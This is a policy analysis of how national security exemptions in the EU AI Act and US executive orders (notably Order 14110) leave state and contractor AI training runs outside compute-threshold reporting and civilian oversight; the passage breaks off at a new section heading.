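# National security exemptions and state AI training outside domestic oversight

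## What AI training rules require and what a national security exemption removes

Since 2023 the European Union, the United States and several other governments have adopted rules that make developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disclose what they are building. The rules usually apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and they require the developer to notify a regulator, test the model, report accidents, or some combination of these. Most of the rules exclude military, intelligence and other national security work, some explicitly and others only through how they define who must comply. In this report, a national security exemption is any provision or limit on a law's scope that has this effect.

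Suppose a company trains a language model with 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and plans to sell it in the EU. That exceeds the threshold of 10^25 in the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text of the Act, requires the company to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition, notes that developers allocate their computing resources before training starts. The notice can therefore be due long before training ends. The model then goes on a public list, and the company must give the regulator risk assessments and incident reports for as long as it offers the model.

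The second time, the defence ministry of an EU country runs the same code on the same chips and produces the same model for its own analysts. Under the AI Act, the ministry doesn't have to notify the Commission, and the Commission has no right to ask about the model. Depending on the country, the ministry may have told its minister, its lawyers or a parliamentary committee in closed session, but it need not tell anyone else.

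### Why regulators count arithmetic

A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them by running data through the model over and over, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. One arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for a run measures its size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) warns against confusing this total with the speed of the machine, which is measured in FLOP per second. Its example is the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second at a common precision, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP over a week. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes some 53,000 A100s for a week, or about 4,400 for twelve weeks, though real runs need more because chips sit idle some of the time.

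After the main run, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, more carefully chosen data. Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures put the computation this takes at around 1% of the main run, with one case at about 14%. Later improvements of this kind can add as much ability as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. A ministry that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own files can therefore make it considerably more capable without starting a run large enough to draw a regulator's attention.

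A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, a figure now under review. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10^26. Regulators care mainly about what a model can do, which nobody can measure before the model exists, but they can know the size of the training run in advance. Heim and Koessler base the case for thresholds on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall as its training computation rises, since lower error tends to come with greater ability. The figure is also easy to calculate, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the customer's code. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large runs are detectable because they need big buildings that use a lot of power, and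 that they need scarce chips, which governments can keep from some buyers.

Training compute is a crude proxy for risk, as defenders of compute thresholds admit. Heim and Koessler want thresholds only as an "initial filter" to help a regulator decide which models to test, with the test results deciding what happens next. Researchers disagree about even this limited role. The position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts those who favour well-made thresholds with those who would drop them as poor proxies and those who would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed threshold. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the low end, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP of training today would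 take 10^24 in a little over two years. Developers can also shift computation from training to use. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps 10^24 if it could reason at length or try many times.

### Four duties

The duties that can attach to a run fall into four kinds.

- Notifying a regulator that the run is happening or is about to. The AI Act's two-week notice is one example. Order 14110 likewise made companies tell the US government about ongoing or planned work above its threshold.
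- Reporting a cluster, meaning a large group of connected chips, whatever its owner does with it. Order 14110 set this line at 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits per second. That is roughly 320,000 A100s, enough in theory to complete a 10^26 run in under twelve days.
- Testing and documenting the model. For general-purpose models, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* defines as those that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, the developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 it must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model against theft.
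- Reporting incidents. *Article 55*, again in Mishcon de Reya's edition, obliges developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

The US examples are no longer in force. An executive order replaced part of the old system in June 2026, and its provisions on sharing models with the government are "purely voluntary", according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Regulators also depend heavily on developers to report honestly. Ansari's hardware survey found that the EU, the US and the UK have not built any independent technical means of checking the computation figures that developers report. If a developer has no duty to report, a regulator has very little other information.

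### Four ways out

A state programme can escape these duties in four ways, and a legislature that wanted to close the gap would have to do something different in each case.

The most direct way to remove national security AI from these rules is an express exemption. Under *Article 2* in Mishcon de Reya's edition, the AI Act does not apply to AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the entity involved is an army or a private contractor. The legislators who wrote such a clause can delete it by ordinary amendment.

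Some rules exclude the military without mentioning it, because they bind only companies or only models that someone puts on the market. Heim and Koessler describe the duties in Order 14110 as duties on companies, which would leave out government laboratories. The AI Act has a similar limit in addition to its express exclusion. Its definition of a provider (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes public authorities, but for general-purpose models it covers only those that place the model on the market. The European Commission also confirms that research and development before release fall outside the law. Even if the EU removed the express exclusion, a ministry that trained a model and kept it in-house might still have no duties under the Act for the model itself. Closing that gap would mean redefining who the law binds.

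The third way a state can fall outside the rules is a constitutional bar, where the lawmaker lacks the power to bind that state. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, so the EU cannot regulate an intelligence service's core work. How far this bar extends is disputed. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) cites a 2020 judgment, *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the EU's Court of Justice confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity. EU law still applies when a state makes private firms do something in a field that EU law touches. On that reading, the AI Act's exclusion, which also covers private entities, goes further than the treaty requires, and a future judgment might narrow it. The same problem arises in federal systems when a US state such as California writes rules on AI and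 the developer is a federal agency.

Finally, secrecy can prevent enforcement even when a valid rule covers the programme, because nobody who could enforce the rule knows there is anything to enforce. The Commission may classify a model it was never notified of, but only if it "becomes aware" of the model. Barnett examines the same problem between governments that have agreed to limit AI training and want to check on each other. A state may refuse inspectors access to military data centres and classified research, and the refusal does damage even if the state is hiding nothing, because its rivals cannot confirm that. A domestic regulator without security clearance is in much the same position as those rivals.

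Secrecy has physical limits, though, because large clusters draw a lot of power and give off heat that infrared sensors can detect. Barnett adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so recruiting them into a hidden programme might attract notice. But according to Ansari's hardware survey, power readings cannot be used to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. My guess is that the exemption is not a loophole in every case, and that outsiders will often know that a military data centre exists but not what runs in it.

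These routes overlap. The ministry in the example has an express exemption, falls outside the relevant definition and is protected by a treaty. It will probably also disclose nothing, but that isn't evasion because it has no duty to disclose.

Distributed training means training one model on hardware at several distant sites, with a single organisation coordinating the work. Each site typically trains its own copy on a share of the data, and the sites merge their results at intervals. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how a developer could split a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a modest workload and none sees the total. This could help a developer stay under a regulatory threshold, but an exempt defence ministry has no threshold to avoid. If an exempt state does gain from spreading a run across sites, the gain must have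 another source, such as easier access to electricity or less attention from foreign intelligence services.

### Oversight from outside and from inside

A national security exemption removes external oversight. Regulators, courts and the public, who do not answer to the security establishment, can no longer find out about a programme and object to it. The exemption leaves in place whatever internal checks a ministry has, strict or weak. These include reviews by the security establishment's own lawyers, inspectors and testers, and orders from the head of government.

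Those internal checks can be strict, but a later administration can remove them by signing a new memorandum. The US security memorandum of 2024, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. A new presidential memorandum replaced it in June 2026. EPIC, a privacy group that had wanted stronger rules, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text has no comparable framework. The new memorandum still orders testing and evaluation of AI systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

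### The case for exemptions and the case against

*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, gives three reasons for the exemption. The first is that "national security remains the sole responsibility of Member States". The second, for military AI, is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework", particularly where lethal force is involved. The third is the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work.

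They do not spell those needs out, but secrecy must be one of the most important. A ministry that notified the Commission under Article 52 would have to hand over information showing that its model met the threshold, and the Commission would then have to keep the model on a published list. The article protects trade secrets and intellectual property in that list but does not mention state secrets. American officials put more weight on speed. The June 2026 memorandum refers to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

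The competence argument is the strongest in law, but it settles only which government may regulate the ministry, not whether any government does. Recital 24 itself relies on "specific national rules" for security activities. If a member state has no such rules for training large models, the exclusion leaves the ministry's training unregulated.

The best-known American case against these exemptions is *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, which Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey, two civil liberties lawyers, wrote for Just Security in December 2023. They argued that Order 14110 and the draft policy that followed it created a "two-tiered approach", with a "separate—and likely less protective—set of rules" for the agencies whose systems can do people the most harm. They pointed to the secret algorithms the Department of Homeland Security uses to pick out travellers for scrutiny,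 and to the FBI's use of facial recognition, a technology behind six reported false arrests or imprisonments of Black people by police. They also objected that too little is public for outsiders to judge what safeguards exist. The same month, the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, asked the government to remove its "wholesale exemptions" for intelligence agencies and national security systems.

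While the AI Act was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) argued in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* that it is "practically and legally impossible to define ex ante" a technology that serves national security alone. Its example was Pegasus, spyware that NSO Group sold for security purposes and that police forces allegedly used as well. ECNL warned that a national security exemption could let governments revive even the AI uses that the Act bans. Vogiatzoglou also worries about abuse but doubts that the exclusion will matter as much in practice, because agencies rely on commercial suppliers, and those that also sell to civilian customers may not find it worthwhile to build a separate, non-compliant product.

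Nearly all of this evidence concerns the use of AI on people, such as in arrests, so it applies only partly to training. Heim and Koessler's argument for reporting training runs is that more computation tends to produce more capable models, which do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals their makers never intended. This applies regardless of who owns the chips. A defender of exemptions can answer that reporting rules exist to show the government what private firms are doing, and that the government already knows about its own runs. But this assumes the government is a single body. A defence ministry's knowledge does not automatically reach the civilian agency that understands AI risks, and in the EU the regulator belongs to a different level of government.

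Patel and Toomey wanted the same baseline standards for every agency, with "narrow—and transparent—modifications where strictly justified by specific national security needs". They also wanted an independent body modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress set up after the attacks of September 2001 to review counterterrorism programmes. They did not ask for full publicity, and a body whose members held security clearances would meet much of the objection based on secrecy. It would not meet the constitutional objection, because the EU cannot create such a body for a member state's intelligence service.

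## The EU AI Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security AI

The AI Act's national security exemption, which the law calls an exclusion, is in Article 2(3). It has three paragraphs, reproduced in full in Mishcon de Reya's edition, and two of them apply only to "AI systems". Under the Act, an AI system is a usable product made up of one or more models and the software that feeds them input and acts on their output. The compute thresholds apply to models, so whether the exclusion covers a training run depends partly on the word "systems".

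### What the three paragraphs cover

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to areas "outside the scope of Union law", where the EU could not legislate anyway, and it may not affect the member states' competence (their legal power to act) over national security. This holds whatever type of entity a state has entrusted with the task, so a private company that runs an intelligence database for a government can rely on it too. The competence clause limits the whole Act, including the rules on models, but it is unclear what would "affect" a state's competence. A defence ministry would argue that a duty to send the Commission a form about a training run would do so. A company that trained a model on its own initiative and later sold it to an army would have more difficulty making that argument.

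The next paragraph is more specific and probably matters more in practice. It excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, which includes a developer building a system for itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the exclusion depends on what a system is for, not who runs it. The Act therefore doesn't cover targeting software that a private contractor operates for an army, but it does cover an arms manufacturer's software for screening job applicants. Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, warns that regulators can ask a firm for its record of why it considers a product exclusively military.

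The last paragraph of Article 2(3) covers systems that never enter the EU. Elsewhere in Article 2, the Act applies to providers and users in other countries if people in the Union use the output of their systems, a rule legislators included to stop companies from avoiding the Act by running everything abroad. Article 2(3) makes an exception when the output is used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, the Act would not apply to the system of a US firm that analyses satellite images on its own servers in the United States and sends a European army a list of suspected missile sites.

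### Systems with more than one purpose

The "exclusively" condition is hard to meet because most useful software has more than one use. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers how the Act applies when a system's purposes are mixed or change.

| How the system starts out | What happens | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied only for military, defence or national security purposes | The use stays that way | No |
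| Supplied only for those purposes | Someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily | Yes, and whoever uses it that way must make it comply |
| Supplied for those purposes and for civilian or police ones | Any sale | Yes, and the provider must comply |
| Supplied for civilian or police purposes | An army or intelligence service uses it, modified or not | Not to that use |

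The European Commission illustrates the mixed case with a company that sells face recognition, or another tool for identifying people at a distance, to both police forces and security services. The company has to meet the Act's requirements, but an intelligence agency that buys the product can use it to gather intelligence without meeting any of them.

The Commission also states that the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, fall within the Act. That fits the treaty argument for the exclusion, which applies to member states and not EU bodies.

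Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, went further, telling Besliu (2026) in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that the Act "does not explicitly address" dual-use systems. That is too strong, since Recital 24 discusses them at some length. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles, and the only wording on dual use in the article itself is "exclusively" and "in so far". Nobody has to register a military system, so a regulator may not know that one exists until its civilian use has begun.

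### A model that a ministry trains for itself

In the earlier example, a defence ministry trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP for its own analysts. Article 2(3) may not be the reason it has no duties, because the paragraph on purposes mentions only systems, while the duty to notify falls on providers of general-purpose models.

The ministry's model probably falls outside the Act for a more basic reason. Putting a system into service is enough to bring it under the Act, but a general-purpose model is covered only when a provider places it on the market. The Act defines that as a first supply for distribution or use on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity". The ministry does not supply its model to anyone else or use it commercially.

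Companies that keep their best models for internal use raise the same question, which Pistillo (2025) treats as open in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. His argument for covering these models relies on the EU's general guide to product rules, under which commercial activity means providing goods "in a business related context". A company that uses its own model to write its own code arguably does that. But Pistillo doubts that the natural meaning of "placing on the market" extends that far, and the argument is much weaker for a ministry, which isn't running a business.

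Under Recital 97, however, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A chat tool for analysts is such a system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes "that affect the rights of natural persons in the Union", as much intelligence work does. On this reading, the ministry would have to notify the Commission after all.

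That reading is probably wrong. Recital 97 applies the duties on models "in addition to those for AI systems", which presupposes a system that the Act covers, and Article 2(3) excludes the analysts' tool. The competence clause also limits the whole Act, so the ministry could invoke it against any demand for documents about an intelligence model. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

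The Act's research exclusions also cover some of the ministry's work. Article 2(8) excludes development work before release, and Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A defence laboratory that trains a model purely to study training methods could use Article 2(6), but it would lose that exclusion once officers began to rely on the model for operations. Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. In the Commission's example, a town that tests live face recognition on volunteers at a carnival must follow the Act's rules.

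Article 2(8) seems to clash with the duty to notify the Commission, which can arise before training ends. Pistillo separates the question of whether the Act covers a model at all from the question of which duties apply before release to a model it does cover. A company that intends to sell its model must notify the Commission early because of the planned sale, a trigger that is absent when a ministry will never sell its model.

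### A contractor that trains a model for one ministry

Article 2(3) excludes military "AI systems" but does not mention models, and this omission matters more when a private company does the training. Suppose a European AI company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP under a defence contract and installs it on the ministry's servers. The supply is commercial because the company is paid, and the Commission lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as one way to place it on the market. On a literal reading, the company must therefore notify the Commission and meet the other duties on model providers.

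The drafting history makes that reading harder to dismiss. In a compromise text from the Council of member states' governments, reproduced by ECNL, the research exclusion covered "AI systems, including their output". In the final Act it covers "AI systems or AI models, including their output". The drafters therefore added models to the research exclusion but not to the military one a few paragraphs above. This may have been an oversight, or it may reflect a view that the competence clause was enough.

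The company's best defence is the competence clause, because a ministry that commissions a secret model has arguably entrusted the company with a national security task. That defence would work less well for a developer that trains one model for several armies as an ordinary product. The question matters in practice because the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. The Commission seems unlikely to spend its first years of enforcement fighting a member state's defence ministry over a contractor's paperwork, so the ambiguity may last.

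### A commercial model that an army adapts

An army is more likely to start from a commercial model than to train its own. The developer keeps its duties for the original model because it sells that model to civilians. Whether the army takes on duties depends first on how much it changes the model.

The European Commission's rule of thumb is that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^24, or some 2,900 A100 chips running at full speed for twelve weeks. Fine-tuning on an army's own documents would normally take far less. At 1% of the original run, the figure Heim and Koessler give for ordinary fine-tuning, the army would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and their 14% case comes to 2.8 × 10^24. If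 the army doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is still above both examples. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach its threshold.

Even if an army crossed the line, the duties would apply only once it placed the new version on the market, and an army that keeps the model to itself has not done that.

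The position changes if the developer adapts the model on the army's behalf. The Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after the main training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and assess the risks throughout that lifecycle. Taken literally, this makes the army's version legally the same model as the one on public sale, so the developer must give the EU's AI Office a risk assessment that takes the army's version into account. The developer could reply that this version forms part of a military system, which Article 2(3) excludes. That argument is reasonable, but it again depends on stretching a clause about systems to cover a model.

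The Commission has to decide case by case who counts as the modifier of a model, and it considers control over the parameters an important factor. Fine-tuning through a service that the developer hosts leaves that control with the developer. An army that wanted to keep civilian regulators away from its version would therefore do better to fine-tune a copy of the parameters on its own machines. The rule is meant to sort out responsibility along the supply chain, but it also gives defence customers a small additional reason to want the parameters.

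### An intelligence tool that the police take over

The AI Act does not apply to a tool that an intelligence service builds to identify faces in live video from public streets, as long as the service uses it only to gather intelligence. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example and reaches the same result even when a private operator does the work for the service.

Then the service lends the tool to the police, who want to find a robbery suspect. This is law enforcement, so the Act applies from the first day, and the police have to check that the tool complies before they use it. The Act also bans police from using live remote identification in public places, except to search for victims of certain crimes, prevent threats such as terrorist attacks, or find suspects of listed offences. The Commission treats prior authorisation by a judge or an independent authority as the main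 principle. If the suspect's offence isn't on the list, the police may not use the tool, although the service can keep using it.

The bans have applied since February 2025, but the EU has postponed many of the obligations for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes much police AI. The new date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, according to Modulos. A police force that takes over an intelligence tool before then is subject to the bans but not to most of the technical paperwork.

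Providers will in any case find it hard to produce the records that the high-risk rules require on how they built a system and what data they used. Aljosa Ajanovic of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, told Besliu that a check at the moment of civilian use comes too late for regulators to fully examine how the developer collected the data, trained the model or chose its assumptions. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replied that defence systems already pass through procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Both can be right, because those standards may produce a reliable weapon without producing the records a civilian regulator needs, especially if the training data are secret.

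If the tool contains a large general-purpose model, the transfer might also bring that model under the Act, since Recital 97 ties the duties for such models to the systems the Act covers. Recital 24 makes whoever puts the tool to the new use, in this case the police, responsible for compliance. It does not explain how a police force could notify the Commission about a training run that an intelligence service carried out years earlier.

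### European defence projects with civilian relatives

The European Defence Fund, the EU's budget for military research, supports AI projects such as FaRADAI and EU-GUARDIAN. Besliu describes FaRADAI as an €18 million project, involving the German sensor maker HENSOLDT, to develop AI that adapts in military settings with little data. EU-GUARDIAN, worth €13.5 million and led by the Spanish company Indra, automates the response to cyber incidents on military networks. These descriptions suggest specialised systems, and nothing in them indicates a training run close to 10^25 FLOP.

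Indra also sells a product called IndraMind for defence and for modernising civil infrastructure. Under Recital 24, a system that Indra markets for both purposes falls within the Act, while EU-GUARDIAN stays outside as long as only military networks use it. Indra may employ the same engineers on both. According to Besliu, neither Indra nor HENSOLDT explained what internal controls stop data, knowledge and tools from moving between military and civilian work. HENSOLDT does say it has not deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes.

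The EU pays for these projects, but no EU institution has the authority to track a system once its project ends. Gambula attributes this to the member states' sovereignty. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is a research and development instrument "and does not go further than that". These projects are perhaps the clearest case of the exclusion leaving the EU uninformed, because the EU itself financed them.

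### How the clause grew

The exclusion in the Commission's original 2021 proposal was much shorter. It covered AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. According to ECNL, the first big change came in a text that the Slovenian government put forward while it chaired the Council, which added exclusions for national security, scientific research and development work.

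Member states' governments drove the expansion. In her Verfassungsblog article, Vogiatzoglou describes a long contest in which the governments mark out areas for themselves and the EU's Court of Justice attaches conditions. After the Court ruled against them in 2020, the governments tried to add an exception for both public and private actors to a proposed regulation on electronic privacy, whose fate was still uncertain when she wrote. Almost the same wording then went into the AI Act in the last stage of negotiations. She blames the member states collectively.

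EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (September 2023) warned of a "huge regulatory gap" while negotiators were still considering the exclusion and a similar one in the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

The final exclusion is wider than the one in the 2021 proposal in most respects. It adds defence and national security, covers private entities, and extends to foreign systems whose output is used in the Union for the excluded purposes. It is narrower in one respect. The proposal excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", which could be read literally to exempt a system permanently because it was built for an army, even if the police later used it. The final text drops the word "developed" and considers each sale or use. The civil liberties groups lost the main argument, but the Act does apply to a military system when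 it is put to civilian use.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The exclusion seems to be unchanged. The regulation's opening recitals deal with late technical standards, compliance costs and a new ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) highlights delayed high-risk duties, the new bans, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. Modulos, writing after the Omnibus took effect, still describes the exclusion in Article 2(3) in its earlier terms. Modulos is a software company and its summary isn't conclusive, so anyone relying on the exclusion would need to check the consolidated text.

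### The conflict with the Court of Justice

On 6 October 2020 the Court decided two sets of cases about surveillance. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made telecoms and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. *Privacy International* concerned British rules under which telecoms companies handed such data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. The governments argued that national security lay outside EU law. The Court disagreed, because the rules imposed duties on companies in a field that EU privacy law covered. In its guidelines, the European Commission quotes the central statement in *Privacy International* that a national measure that protects national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

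Vogiatzoglou objects that Article 2(3) shelters private firms, although the Court confined the exception to governmental activity. This objection carries weight because the Court's rulings interpret the EU treaties, which override any regulation. The Court has also long insisted on reading security exceptions strictly.

Supporters start from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of member states. This answer is weak by itself, because the governments relied on the same article in 2020 and lost. A better answer, which Recital 24 does not give, is that the 2020 cases were about national governments setting aside existing EU laws, whereas in the AI Act the EU's own legislators decided the scope of a new law. They didn't have to regulate every military use of AI just because EU law could reach some of it. That seems right for the paragraph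 on military systems, but it is less convincing for the competence clause, which refers back to the treaty and so is subject to whatever limits the Court has found there.

If so, the rulings are more likely to limit what the exclusion covers than to strike it down. The Court's definition of national security covers activities capable of "seriously destabilising" a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. It has held that road safety and the administration of justice don't qualify. It treats public security as a separate category covering more general and lasting risks, and the AI Act does apply to AI for public security. Vogiatzoglou finds the two categories hard to distinguish in practice, and impossible for a developer to distinguish when it puts a system on the market. She reports fears that governments will stretch the exclusion to border management, and she expects national authorities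 to apply it differently from one another.

The outcome of this dispute matters less for training runs than for surveillance. Even if the Court confined the exclusion to purely governmental activity, a ministry that trained a model on its own machines with its own staff would remain outside the Act. A contractor would be in a weaker position, because it could no longer rely on the competence clause to make up for the absence of the word "models" from the exclusion.

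EU data protection law may be a more immediate constraint. It also excludes national security, but the Court already applies its distinction between governmental and private activity to that exclusion. Vogiatzoglou argues that if private firms such as internet providers first collected the personal data, EU data protection rules and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still govern how a security agency's AI uses them. A ministry that trained a model on its citizens' phone records could therefore have to answer to a data protection authority but not to the AI Office. If it trained the model only on data about people outside the EU, data protection law would not constrain it either.

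## US executive measures, from Executive Order 14110 to the 2026 security memorandum

The US federal government has no equivalent to the limit on the EU's powers that shapes the EU's exclusion. The president commands the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and could order them to report every large training run to a civilian department. Neither President Biden nor President Trump did so. Between 2023 and 2026 both issued orders and memoranda on AI that treated the security agencies separately from everyone else, a policy choice that a president could reverse by signing a new order.

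### Who had to report under Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), was the most comprehensive American reporting rule. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose separate, differently worded duties for models and computing clusters.

The duty on models applied to "companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. These companies had to tell the government about current or planned training, how they protected it from attack, who held the finished parameters, and how the model did in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find its flaws and dangerous abilities). The duty on clusters applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed one. They had to report the cluster's existence, location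 and computing power.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. An intelligence agency's hacking model could closely fit that description. The order also set numerical thresholds that would apply until Commerce wrote its own in consultation with the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and others. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, and the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23.

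Commerce's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to check that industry can support the national defence. Commerce first used this authority for AI on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models.

The choice of statute probably explains much of the order's wording. In the proposed rule that followed (Federal Register, 2024), Commerce argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were adopting AI, so the government needed to know how many companies could supply advanced models and how reliable those models were. This treats the military as a customer, with Commerce checking the suppliers on its behalf. The drafters could therefore have left out the military's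 own training runs without deciding to shield them.

### Whether an agency's own run counted

The order's text is fairly clear about who had to report models. The duty applied to "companies", while the order defines "agency" separately and uses that word when it gives government bodies a task. An agency that trained a 10^26-operation model with its own staff and machines therefore did not have to report it.

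The wording on clusters is looser, since a federal agency is an organisation in the ordinary sense. But the drafters did not use the word "agencies" there either, and a power to survey industry is an odd basis for questioning the National Security Agency (NSA).

Commerce's September 2024 proposal would have put both duties on "covered U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and any entity organised under the laws of the United States or of a jurisdiction within it. The Federal Register text neither names nor exempts federal agencies. Its definition of a company covers non-profit bodies and potentially universities, research centres and any other "organized group of persons". A lawyer could try to argue that an agency created by Congress is an entity organised under US law.

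The rest of the document makes that reading hard to believe. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and described all of them as "well-resourced technology companies". It promised to keep submissions confidential as business information but made no arrangements for classified material. Notifications were to go to an ordinary departmental email address, which no intelligence agency could have used to describe a secret training run. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's guide for clients, discusses the covered persons in enough detail to point out that subsidiaries seem to be missing. It doesn't mention federal agencies, though this is weak evidence because the guide is written for companies.

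So an agency's own training run was almost certainly outside the rule, because the rule limited who had to report. No clause mentioned national security as a ground for exemption.

The proposed regulation did not exempt companies whose customer was an intelligence service or whose work was secret. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and these contractors are entities organised under US law. Read literally, the proposal would have required a laboratory contractor to tell Commerce about a training run of 10^26 operations, while NSA employees could have carried out the same run without reporting it. Commerce might have dealt with this in a final rule, but the order behind the proposal lasted only another four months.

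### One data centre or several

Under Order 14110, machines counted as a reportable cluster only if they were all "in a single datacenter". Commerce's proposal dropped that condition and changed several others.

| | Order 14110, interim test | Commerce's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports a training run | Companies | Covered U.S. persons |
| Who reports a cluster | Companies, individuals, other organisations or entities | Covered U.S. persons |
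| Size of run | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Over 10^26, with biological models left to a separate survey |
| Speed of cluster | 10^20 operations a second | Over 10^20 operations a second |
| Network between machines | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Location | One data centre | No condition |
| Timing | Ongoing | Quarterly, looking six months ahead |

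Suppose a company has two data centres in different states, each capable of 8 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 256,000 of the A100 chips described earlier. Neither site reaches 10^20, so under the order the company has no cluster to report to Commerce. Together the sites could in theory complete a run of 10^26 operations in just over seven days. The company would still have to report any larger run, because the threshold for models counts total operations wherever they take place.

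Under Commerce's proposal, the two sites might count as one cluster if a fast enough link joined them, but it is debatable whether a cable between two states qualifies as the "data center networking" the proposal required. Sites that exchange updates only occasionally over slower links would not count as a single cluster under either test.

Under the cluster rule, a commercial operator had to report the location and capacity of its cluster even when it rented the machines to an agency, although the agency had no duty to report its models. Commerce would have had a partial list of the machines on which the state could train its largest models, but no information about the training itself. Machines spread over several smaller sites would have dropped off the list. This is one of the few cases in which distributed training could have given an exempt agency some secrecy at home, and the rule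 no longer exists. The order's provisions on foreign cloud customers contained the same single-site condition.

Trump's revocation of Order 14110 removed the instruction to collect these reports, but Commerce still has the underlying power through the Defense Production Act and an older executive order on that act. As long as Congress keeps the act in force, a future president could revive reporting by companies without new legislation. Reporting by agencies would not need the act, since the president can order them to report.

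### Separate rules for national security systems

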